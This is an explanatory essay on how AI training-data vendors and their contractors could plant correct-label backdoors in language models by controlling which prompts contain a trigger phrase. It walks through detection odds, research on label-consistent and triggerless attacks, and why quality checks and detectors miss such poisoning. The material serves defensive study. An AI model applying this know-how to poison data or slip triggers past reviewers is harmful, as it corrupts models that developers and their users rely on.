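# Backdoors planted through vendor-written prompts and demonstrations

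## How vendors come to write the prompts that train a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that stays dormant until a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole topic. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Much of the training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, comes from vendors, outside companies that hire people to produce data and sell it to AI developers, their clients. Besides judging a model's answers, vendors often write the prompts and sometimes the answers.

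Suppose a client wants a model that sorts customers' letters into complaints and praise, and a vendor both writes and sorts the letters used to train it. The vendor chooses an ordinary phrase, such as "to be honest", as a trigger and puts it only in letters of praise. Those letters really are praise, so every label (the judgement attached to a text) is correct. But if the phrase appears often enough, the model may come to treat it as a sign of praise in itself. The model would then have a backdoor that could make it sort an angry letter as praise if the letter contained the phrase.

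The vendor could also take a cruder approach and write complaints that contain the phrase, then label them as praise. This is wrong-label poisoning, called "dirty-label" in the literature. When the labels are accurate, it is correct-label, or "clean-label", poisoning. A vendor who only labels letters supplied by the client can carry out wrong-label poisoning, but correct-label poisoning requires control over the letters themselves. Whether real vendors have that control depends on how developers train their models and whom they pay for each part of the training data.

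### The stages after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the internet. The pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is OpenAI's full account of how it turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The models are obsolete, but the paper is unusually open about where each piece of data came from, and the training stages it describes are still the clearest introduction to the subject.

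Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A contractor receives or invents a prompt, the input text that the model will learn to respond to, which can be anything from one question to a whole dialogue. The contractor then writes the answer a good assistant would give. The prompt and answer together form a demonstration, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. Nobody has to rate answers at this stage because the written answer serves as the label.

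In the next stage, preference collection, the model writes the answers and people compare them. OpenAI gave each contractor between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking from best to worst. Every ranking contains several preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one prompt can appear in the data dozens of times.

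Those pairs train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as its score. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where x is the prompt, a is the answer the contractor preferred, b is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value shrinks as the score of a climbs above the score of b. The same x stands on both sides of the subtraction. The contractor's verdict settles which answer counts as a and which as b, and nothing in the formula registers whether x was a strange or loaded thing to ask in the first place.

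In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then nudges the chat model towards answers that score higher. Left to itself this process tends to find odd answers that happen to please the reward model, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning had produced:

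r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

Here y is the new answer, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and earlier models give to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text to stop the model from losing older skills. No person judges the answers while this runs. The reward model scores them based on the contractors' past judgements, and the only new material from outside is the prompts.

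### Who wrote the prompts in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a vendor. The other source of prompts was its own customers, who had typed requests into a test page for the models. Ouyang and colleagues counted the prompts from each source, and the figures for the training data are these:

| Stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
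|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Contractors | No separate judge |
| Preference rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | The model | Contractors |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The model | The reward model |

Contractors therefore supplied 89% of the prompts in the demonstrations, 20% of those behind the reward model and none in the final stage. The 89% represents 11,295 prompts, but contractors must have written considerably fewer instructions than that. OpenAI asked for some prompts in the form of an instruction plus several worked examples, then built many training items from each by pairing the same instruction with different examples. This does little to reduce the risk of poisoning, since a phrase that a contractor put into one instruction would have been copied into every item built from it.

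The same habit made the contractors' prompts long. They averaged 437 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while the answers to them averaged 38. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens, and the answers to them 88. So in most of the demonstration data, the prompt was more than eleven times as long as the answer. A reviewer who read the answers closely and skimmed the prompts would have skimmed nearly all of the text.

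OpenAI paid contractors to write prompts for its first instruction-following model because hardly anyone sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which was bad at following them. After the new model went into beta in early 2021, customers began to send it requests it could handle, and these became the prompts for later rounds. Somebody still has to make up requests for any skill a model lacks, because users rarely ask for it. Using customers' prompts also brings obligations. OpenAI used only those from users who had seen a notice about training, and it filtered the training prompts for personal information.

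Customers are also outsiders, and one could in principle attempt the same attack, but individual customers had less influence than contractors. OpenAI accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. In the data for the reward model, a customer contributed about five prompts on average. Each of the 40 contractors would have written about 165 if they had shared their part of that work evenly.

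In Anthropic's early work, the same person wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker typed a message, the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. Conversations averaged about four comparisons. In a second set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The chosen reply became part of the dialogue, so the worker's choice also shaped the prompt for the next comparison.

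This arrangement produced roughly 160,000 comparisons. When Anthropic first looked at who was contributing, about 20 people accounted for some 80% of the data. It chose which workers to keep by spot-checking their writing, assuming that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. It did not filter them by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's, and it later found that its own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The spot checks covered the workers' prompts, which a check on ratings would not have done. But Anthropic was looking for sophistication and variety, and a worker with a hidden purpose could write prompts that had both.

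Later that year, Anthropic used the same process, with only the helpfulness feedback, to train the starting models for *Constitutional AI* (2022). It also released the helpfulness data publicly, and researchers have since built a poisoning experiment on the Bai dataset.

### The work in 2025 and 2026

In those early projects the developer picked its contractors more or less one by one. OpenAI tested candidates on how well they flagged sensitive text and whether their rankings matched its researchers', and it answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic invited its preferred crowdworkers to a Slack channel. By 2025 much of this work had passed to companies that recruit and manage the workers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among them, and reported that they recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors,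 in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake, once a job site for college graduates, earns nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

The fullest description of the work comes from the journalist Josh Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 of the people doing it. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) follows a writer he calls Katya into a Mercor project where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts that somebody might put to a chatbot, the ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training, or why.

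The checklists, which the trade calls rubrics, are the newest part. Software is easy to train on because a computer can test whether code runs. There is no such test for a legal memo or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to list what a good one contains, and a person or a program can then grade answers against the list. Because a rubric can grade answers that nobody has written yet, its author's judgement has a more lasting effect than a ranking of the InstructGPT kind, which only orders a few existing answers.

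Many specialised tasks have grown up around this core. Dzieza found that some people grade other people's rubrics, and some write the ideal answer from a colleague's rubric. Others write out every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Clients sometimes want only prompts that their current model fails on, and contractors spend hours looking for its weak spots. A screenwriter named Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Writing in Longreads, Fowler describes typing rubrics into a shared table and queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

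In a type of project that Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants, lawyers or bankers acts as a real team in its profession would, with its own email accounts and calendars. The team produces a hundred or more documents about an imaginary undertaking, such as a mining company's decision on whether to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that a model fails, and then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. The prompt in effect now includes all of these documents as well as a question. A reviewer can ask whether the answer to the task is right, but it is much harder to say what would make the meeting notes right when the whole company is made up.

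Vendors may not always know how the prompts they sell were written. They prohibit AI use and install software that monitors contractors' screens. One contractor Dzieza interviewed, whose time allowance per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, switched off the monitoring, used one chatbot to help her write prompts, and asked another to make them sound more human. She wanted to keep her job, and nothing suggests a malicious motive, but the vendor seems to have accepted the prompts as her own work.

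All of this evidence comes from reporting that relies largely on pseudonymous workers and largely concerns one company. It does not show what share of any particular model's training prompts came from vendors. The 2022 count does not show this either, because the models, methods and market have all changed since then. The reporting does establish that a vendor's staff now write prompts, answers and grading criteria within a single project, and that the first people to check the result are often other workers at a later stage of the same process.

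### Choosing prompts, writing answers, judging answers

These are three different powers, and a vendor may hold any combination of them.

A vendor that only judges receives the client's prompts with answers from the client's own model, and says which answer is better. A dishonest vendor can do harm by favouring bad answers, but the client can look for these wrong labels by having someone else judge the same items. A vendor that writes answers to the client's prompts has more ways to do harm because the model will imitate what it writes, but anything it inserts is visible in the text.

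Power over the prompts works differently, because no single item has to contain anything false. The vendor controls the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of prompt, phrase or topic occurs in the training data. In the example of the letters, each letter was ordinary and correctly labelled. The problem was which letters contained the phrase, and that is visible only across the whole collection. Choosing prompts does not by itself let a vendor dictate what the model will say, so this power is most dangerous when combined with one of the other two. How much it can do alone has to be tested by experiment.

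In 2022, OpenAI partly separated the tasks of writing prompts, writing answers and judging answers. Contractors wrote both the prompts and the answers for most of the demonstrations, but in the ranking stage they mainly judged answers to customers' prompts, and they supplied no prompts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose prompts and judged answers, while the model wrote the answers. In the Mercor project that Katya joined, the contractors did all three. Splitting these tasks between companies is an obvious safeguard, though the client would lose some of the convenience it is paying for.

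### The Mercor breach

The vendor itself doesn't have to be dishonest. A single contractor could try to plant a backdoor, and so could an intruder who gained the ability to change files on the vendor's systems. Intruders got into a large vendor in the spring of 2026, though public reports describe theft rather than tampering.

The breach came through LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. A hacking group known as TeamPCP planted code in it that collected passwords and other credentials from the machines that ran it. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) that it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code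 and database records.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a June letter to its contractors, confirms that someone had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. These dates do not quite fit The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which reports that the poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared only on 27 March and stayed up for about 40 minutes. Mercor's dates for the intrusion are probably more reliable, because the company had investigated its own systems by the time it sent the letter.

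The Next Web, citing Wired, reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The clients were worried about secrecy, because the intruders may have seen how each company selects its data, what instructions it gives labellers and how it plans its training. Nolan also described reports that clients' datasets had been exposed, but said the reports were unconfirmed.

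These accounts all describe copying, and none reports that anyone altered a dataset. That is only mildly reassuring in Mercor's case, because its letter is about contractors' personal information and would not be expected to mention training data. It is also unclear whether the intruders could have changed anything. The theft could still help someone poison a dataset later, because anyone who knows a client's selection criteria and labelling instructions knows roughly what a planted item would have to look like to be accepted.

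A brief search found no public case of a vendor planting a trigger in a client's data. The search was far from exhaustive, but even an exhaustive one would be weak evidence, because a working backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears. The business is also secretive. Dzieza reports that contractors who discover which client they are working for are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and that their contracts let them describe the work only in the broadest terms. A contractor who noticed the same odd phrase in task after task would have few people to ask about it.

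## Why correct labels do not show that the prompts are safe

Training data can be pictured as a pile of pairs, each made up of a prompt x and a label y. How often a particular pair occurs is the product of two things:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x), the prompt distribution, is the share of the pile made up of the prompt x, and p(y | x) is how often that prompt carries the label y. With the customers' letters, p(x) describes which letters are in the pile and p(y | x) describes how people sorted them. The rule holds for any dataset. It is useful here because a vendor that writes prompts controls p(x), while the usual quality checks examine p(y | x).

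### What the usual checks examine

A client can slip in test items, which are prompts whose correct label it already knows, and count how many the vendor mislabels. The count estimates how reliably the vendor labels prompts the client chose, but it doesn't cover the prompts the vendor wrote.

A client can also measure agreement by having two people label the same prompt independently. Both take the prompt as given, so if it is a letter of praise that contains a planted phrase, both will correctly label it as praise, and their agreement will not reveal the phrase.

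A reviewer can also read each prompt with its answer and judge whether the answer suits the prompt. This check comes closest to addressing the problem, because the reviewer at least sees the prompt. But in correct-label poisoning the answer always suits the prompt, so the poisoned examples pass.

A model has to handle prompts it never met in training, so it relies on features that many prompts share, including words and phrases. What the data suggest about a phrase is

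p(positive | phrase) = Σ p(x) · p(positive | x) / Σ p(x)

where both sums run over the prompts that contain the phrase. This is an average of the correct labels, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. A vendor that never touches a label can still move the average anywhere between 0 and 1 by choosing which prompts contain the phrase. If only positive prompts contain it, the average is 1, and the phrase looks like a perfect sign of a positive label.

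Attackers can exploit this without any access to the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a filter that judged email by its words. The attacker filled spam messages with words taken from legitimate email. These messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them made the filter give higher spam scores to legitimate email.

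### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose a client orders 10,000 demonstrations in which the prompt is a product review and the answer is a rating, either positive or negative. The vendor delivers 5,000 of each. Twenty of the positive reviews contain a rare phrase that appears nowhere else in the delivery. All 10,000 ratings are correct, including those twenty, so checking them with test items or a second opinion will find no errors.

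The client then has someone read 200 reviews picked at random. Twenty of the 10,000 reviews contain the phrase, so the sample will include 0.4 of them on average. Each of the twenty has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the reader sees none of them is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The chance of seeing exactly one is another 27%. That review is from a happy customer and has a positive rating, so the reader would find no error to report.

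To notice a repetition, the reader must come across the phrase at least twice:

| Reviews read | Average number with the phrase | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 67% | 6% |
| 500 | 1 | 36% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1% | 93% |

Someone would have to read about 2,160 reviews, more than a fifth of the delivery, to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase twice. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that a reader will recognise an unremarkable phrase several hundred reviews after first seeing it.

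The twenty reviews containing the phrase are suspicious because they are all positive. If the phrase had been added to reviews regardless of their rating, the chance of all twenty being positive would be about one in a million. A computer can search a whole delivery for phrases that appear mostly with one label, but that search checks the prompts rather than the labels, and a client that trusts its label checks may never run it.

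The delivery would pass a label check, but twenty reviews may not be enough to plant a backdoor. Whether the model learns the phrase as a trigger depends partly on what else is in those reviews.

### How a model picks up a phrase

The process is easy to follow in a simple model that gives every word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights of those in a review, and turns the total into a probability p that the review is positive. Training on a positive review raises the weight of every word and phrase in it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and training on a negative review lowers the weights by an amount proportional to p.

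A word like "delivery" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its weight goes up and down and ends up near where it started. The planted phrase occurs only in positive reviews, so its weight can only rise. It rises more when the model gives the correct label a lower probability p. The phrase gains 0.01 units if the rest of the review is strongly positive and p is already 0.99, but 0.4 units, forty times as much, if the review is lukewarm and p is 0.6.

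In the usual method of training language models, the more probable the right answer already is, the smaller the correction. So a phrase that always accompanies one outcome doesn't automatically become a trigger. It also has to help the model predict that outcome better than it could without the phrase.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that a backdoor can be planted with correctly labelled photographs. Earlier researchers had already poisoned data using only correct labels, but they aimed to make a model misjudge particular test items chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would work on any image, and they called their attacks label-consistent.

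The models sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as birds, dogs and aeroplanes, with 5,000 training images in each. The trigger was a small black-and-white pattern in the corner. When the researchers put the pattern on assorted images and falsified the labels, about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a very effective backdoor. They then put the pattern only on images from the target class and kept the correct labels, which mostly failed. Even with the pattern on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class out of ten. The model could already recognise a bird without the pattern, so training did little to make it rely on the pattern.

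The researchers then distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made them hard for a model to classify but still recognisable to a person. With this change, 75 correctly labelled images produced a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. During training, the model's error on these images was low when the pattern was present and stayed high when the researchers removed it, so the model was relying heavily on the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was about the same as without poisoning, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

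These were small image classifiers, so the counts are weak evidence of how many examples a language model would need. The mechanism is more likely than the counts to apply to language models. In that case, the twenty reviews would probably matter more if they were hard to rate than if they were full of praise.

That gives label checks some indirect value. Turner and colleagues found that heavier distortion made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible. Reviews that are hard for a model to rate may also be hard for people, so annotators may disagree about them. Nobody has measured how much protection this offers, and many prompts that are hard for a model are easy for an expert. Clients that order only prompts their current model fails on are ordering the type that leaves the most room for a trigger.

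### Patterns that nobody planted

Paid writers often put phrases that correlate with particular labels into training data without meaning to. The classic evidence dates from 2018 to 2021 and involves now-obsolete models, but it is directly relevant to vendors because it concerns commissioned text.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) examined two large datasets for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second is definitely true, definitely false, or possibly true. To build the datasets, researchers had shown crowdworkers a sentence, often a photo caption, and asked them to write one new sentence of each type. The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the text, as does a vendor that writes positive and negative reviews to fill a quota.

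Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to do this task from the second sentence alone, which should not be possible. On SNLI, the older dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

The workers had taken shortcuts. To write something false, they often added a negative word such as "nobody" or "never", or described somebody as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For something possibly true, they added a reason or purpose. For something definitely true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue, since the possibly true sentences tended to be long and the definitely true ones short.

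Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw an example about dogs running through a field. Its definitely true sentence described them as "animals outdoors", and its possibly true sentence ended with "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of the definitely true label, and purpose clauses were a sign of the possibly true one. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. If so, a single example changed the wording of a dataset written by many people, and whoever chose it probably didn't know it would have that effect.

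They also sorted the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right from the second sentence alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on SNLI as a whole. These models scored at least 92.4% on the easy items but at most 72.7% on the hard ones, so much of their apparent skill came from the workers' habits.

SNLI's collection method was designed to produce labels with high agreement, but the dataset still contained the patterns. Gururangan and colleagues write that "artifacts do not render any particular example incorrect". The fault is in the mixture of examples, p(x). Deleting the offending examples does not easily fix it. If someone removes all the false sentences that contain "no", the word remains mostly in the other two groups and becomes a clue to them instead.

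Individual writers also leave traces in their work. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, all of which recorded who wrote each item. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, in several ways.

With the writer's identity added to each item, the model's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could easily have been chance. When asked to name the writer from the text, the model had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On MultiNLI, where 380 people had written over 400,000 items, the model scored below 0.5.

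Finally, Geva and colleagues tested the model on questions by writers whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The groups were small, some with fewer than 60 questions, so the size of each drop is a rough estimate. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases.

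To check whether a drop in accuracy could mean only that the new writers set harder questions, the researchers took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's items into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on both sets of multiple-choice questions, which difficulty alone would not explain, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. The problem therefore seems worst when a dataset is small and a few people write most of it. Anthropic's early collection of conversations also relied heavily on a few people.

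These habits also affect single words. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) explains how they arise, starting from the strict principle that in a true test of language understanding, no word should reveal the label by itself. "Amazing" may be common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in "amazing that anyone paid for this".

They then imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply and discards some of them. Whenever an example has the word "amazing" and a negative label, the writer throws it away with probability r and draws another. For every positive example with the word that survives, 1 − r negative ones survive. The share of examples with the word that are positive is therefore

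p(positive | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. The writer in this model never changes a label and only decides which correctly labelled examples to keep. A vendor planting a trigger sets r to 1 for one phrase, whereas an honest writer with a mild habit has a small r for many words.

Ordering more data from the same source therefore doesn't help. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so a larger order only brings the observed share closer to 1 / (2 − r). Hiring more writers does help if their habits differ, because each person's favourite words then make up a smaller share of the data. It doesn't help with habits they share, which Gardner and colleagues say can come from instructions given to every annotator. A vendor's management writes those instructions, so a client that insists on a large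 and varied workforce is well protected against a single rogue contractor but much less so against the vendor.

To see whether models pick up weak patterns, Gardner and colleagues gave two trained models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 least tied to it. The model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability when the word was strongly tied to it, by 14.7 percentage points for "definitely true", 12.5 for "definitely false" and 7.9 for "possibly true". Many of the words were ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". A model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. Real inputs are longer than one word, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the shifts may be different in real sentences.

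### Newer models

The old datasets still have the same flaws. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model shown only the second sentence still treats "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading signs of the definitely false label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the one-sentence test on data written by language models and found similar clues, so replacing the human writers does not remove the problem. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI, which suggests that language models share some writing patterns.

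*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun, 2025) is more relevant to chatbots. It studies grammatical templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. If questions about one subject tend to share a template in the training data, a model may learn to associate the template with the subject. In some cases this association overrode the meaning of the question. Shaib and colleagues produced the effect in OLMo-2 models of several sizes with artificial training data, and the models became less accurate on questions about named entities. Using part of a public collection of instructions, they also found signs of the effect in Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, two widely used chat models that newer ones have since replaced.

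This widens the range of possible triggers. A reviewer might eventually notice a rare phrase that keeps recurring, but a recurring sentence structure is much harder to spot when the words change each time.

Such patterns do not always have a large effect on chat models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared training data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task, three Llama models trained directly on preference pairs averaged 40.1% accuracy at 10% contamination and 37.1% at 90%. That drop is small for such a large increase in contamination, but average accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting a backdoor.

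### Why a backdoor looks like any other feature

If honest writers produce the same kind of pattern as dishonest ones, it is unclear what a search for backdoors should look for. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature of the data.

They criticize the habit of treating poisoned items as outliers. The idea comes from a branch of statistics in which most of the data follow a known distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. The known distribution determines what counts as out of place. Nobody has a formal description of what that distribution should look like for photographs. The same is surely true of prompts, and a client that buys prompts because it has none of its own will find it particularly hard to tell which ones are abnormal.

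Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two demonstrations. In the first, they pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and the labels were still correct. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. In the second, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model classify it as a tennis ball, because of how that class looks in ImageNet. By most definitions this would count as a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

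The vendor may have planted the phrase in the twenty reviews, or a contractor who is fond of it may have happened to be writing positive reviews that week. Either could produce exactly the same file, so no test that examines only the file can tell which happened. The client needs information from outside the file, such as who wrote the reviews or how often real customers use the phrase.

All existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues set out where each assumption fails:

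- Some defences assume that poisoned items look different from ordinary ones in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design items that do not.
- Some assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as being small. The hat does not fit.
- Some assume that poisoned items do nothing to improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. Suitably constructed correct-label attacks can break this assumption.
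- Some assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in more examples than an attacker could poison. In real data, many useful features are rare.

The third assumption matters most for prompts written by vendors. If a cat is labelled as a dog, the model learns something false about cats and dogs, which interferes with what it learns from the clean images. But a correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat, or a correctly labelled positive review with a planted phrase, is otherwise a good training example.

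Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, let g(k) be how firmly the model on average assigns the expected label to inputs with the feature, when k training examples contain that feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some number of poisoned examples. The trigger does nothing with no poisoned examples and works with all of them, so g must climb steeply from low to high somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

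They tested this assumption in eight settings, four with falsified labels and four with correct ones, using the same kind of small photographs as Turner and colleagues. It held in seven. In the eighth, there were so many poisoned images that the model could learn the trigger fully from half of them, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller samples of the data fixed this.

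The researchers then used a detection method based on the assumption to pick out the most suspicious images, removed them, and trained again. In one correct-label setting, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 42% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87% to 85%. In all eight settings, final accuracy on images with the trigger was above 83%. With one rival method, based on the idea that poisoned items don't help with clean ones, this accuracy stayed above 85% in all four falsified-label settings, but in one correct-label setting accuracy was only 71%.

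So detection is possible when the assumption is right, even if the labels are correct. But Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each setting, which is feasible for tiny image classifiers but not for a chatbot. The method also finds strong features whether or not anyone planted them. A client might be content with that, since an attacker can use an accidental trigger as well as a deliberate one. However, the model ought to learn some strong features. Reviews that mention a refund probably are mostly negative, and a model that had never seen one would classify reviews less accurately.

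The argument that backdoors and natural features are indistinguishable rests on examples and on the lack of any good description of the data. It rules out a general-purpose detector that works on any dataset without further knowledge, but it does not prove that every search must fail.

### What reviewers do catch

Label checks are still worthwhile because falsifying labels is the easier way to plant a backdoor, and checks can detect it. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to rank all 50,000 by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst contained about 20 of the poisoned images, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random 300. Anyone looking through those 300 would have found several blatantly wrong labels, and one is enough to start an investigation.

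A reviewer may also notice strange text. The best evidence on this is in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, where Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) poisoned three datasets, one each of film reviews, offensive posts and news. Their attack replaces words in existing sentences with near-synonyms and keeps the labels correct. They compared it with two attacks that falsify labels, one that inserts a rare word into each sentence and one that rewrites each sentence to fit a fixed grammatical pattern.

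Three people inspected examples from each attack under two sets of instructions. The results below give the range across the three datasets:

| Attack | Labels judged correct | Score for spotting the poisoned text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, falsified labels | 71–80% | 81–87 |
| Grammatical pattern, falsified labels | 83–93% | 65–74 |
| Synonyms, correct labels | 99–100% | 51–68 |

If attackers falsified the labels in the middle column, inspectors should have judged far fewer than 71% of them correct. The figure is probably this high because Gan and colleagues drew the 300 examples for this test from the whole poisoned training set, as their description suggests, and most of those examples were clean. Their own attack also needed far fewer poisoned examples, only about 40 for the film reviews, which they name as one reason for its high score. The 99–100% is therefore weaker evidence of the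 quality of the poisoned sentences than it seems.

The last column is more informative. It shows how well inspectors could pick out the machine-written sentences in a mix of 40 poisoned and 160 clean ones. The score is the average F1 for the two groups, out of 100, and tossing a coin for each sentence would score about 45. Inspectors were good at spotting rare words that didn't belong in a sentence. With the synonyms, they did only slightly better than chance on the offensive posts, but clearly better on the news. Some of those sentences were rather strange. In one, a "broadcast conference" had become a "transmission meeting".

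These inspectors had two big advantages over a client's reviewer. They knew that something was wrong with some of the sentences, and one sentence in five was poisoned, compared with one in 500 in the delivery of product reviews. However, the synonym attack differs from a backdoor that a vendor might plant, because it has no trigger and is meant to make the model misjudge one sentence chosen in advance.

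All three attacks also alter a sentence that somebody else wrote, and the alteration makes the text detectable. A vendor that writes its own prompts can instead compose a natural sentence that includes the phrase from the start. Gan and colleagues did not test text of that kind, but inspectors would very likely find it harder to detect.

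## Triggers in demonstrations

A vendor that sells demonstrations writes both halves of each training example, the prompt and the answer, and supervised fine-tuning treats the two halves differently. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to make this quantity small:

−Σ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The loss is summed only over the tokens of the answer. The prompt is given as context, so training never scores how well the model could have predicted it. An odd phrase in an answer therefore raises the loss until the model learns it, while an odd phrase in a prompt has little effect unless it helps the model predict the answer, in which case it lowers the loss.

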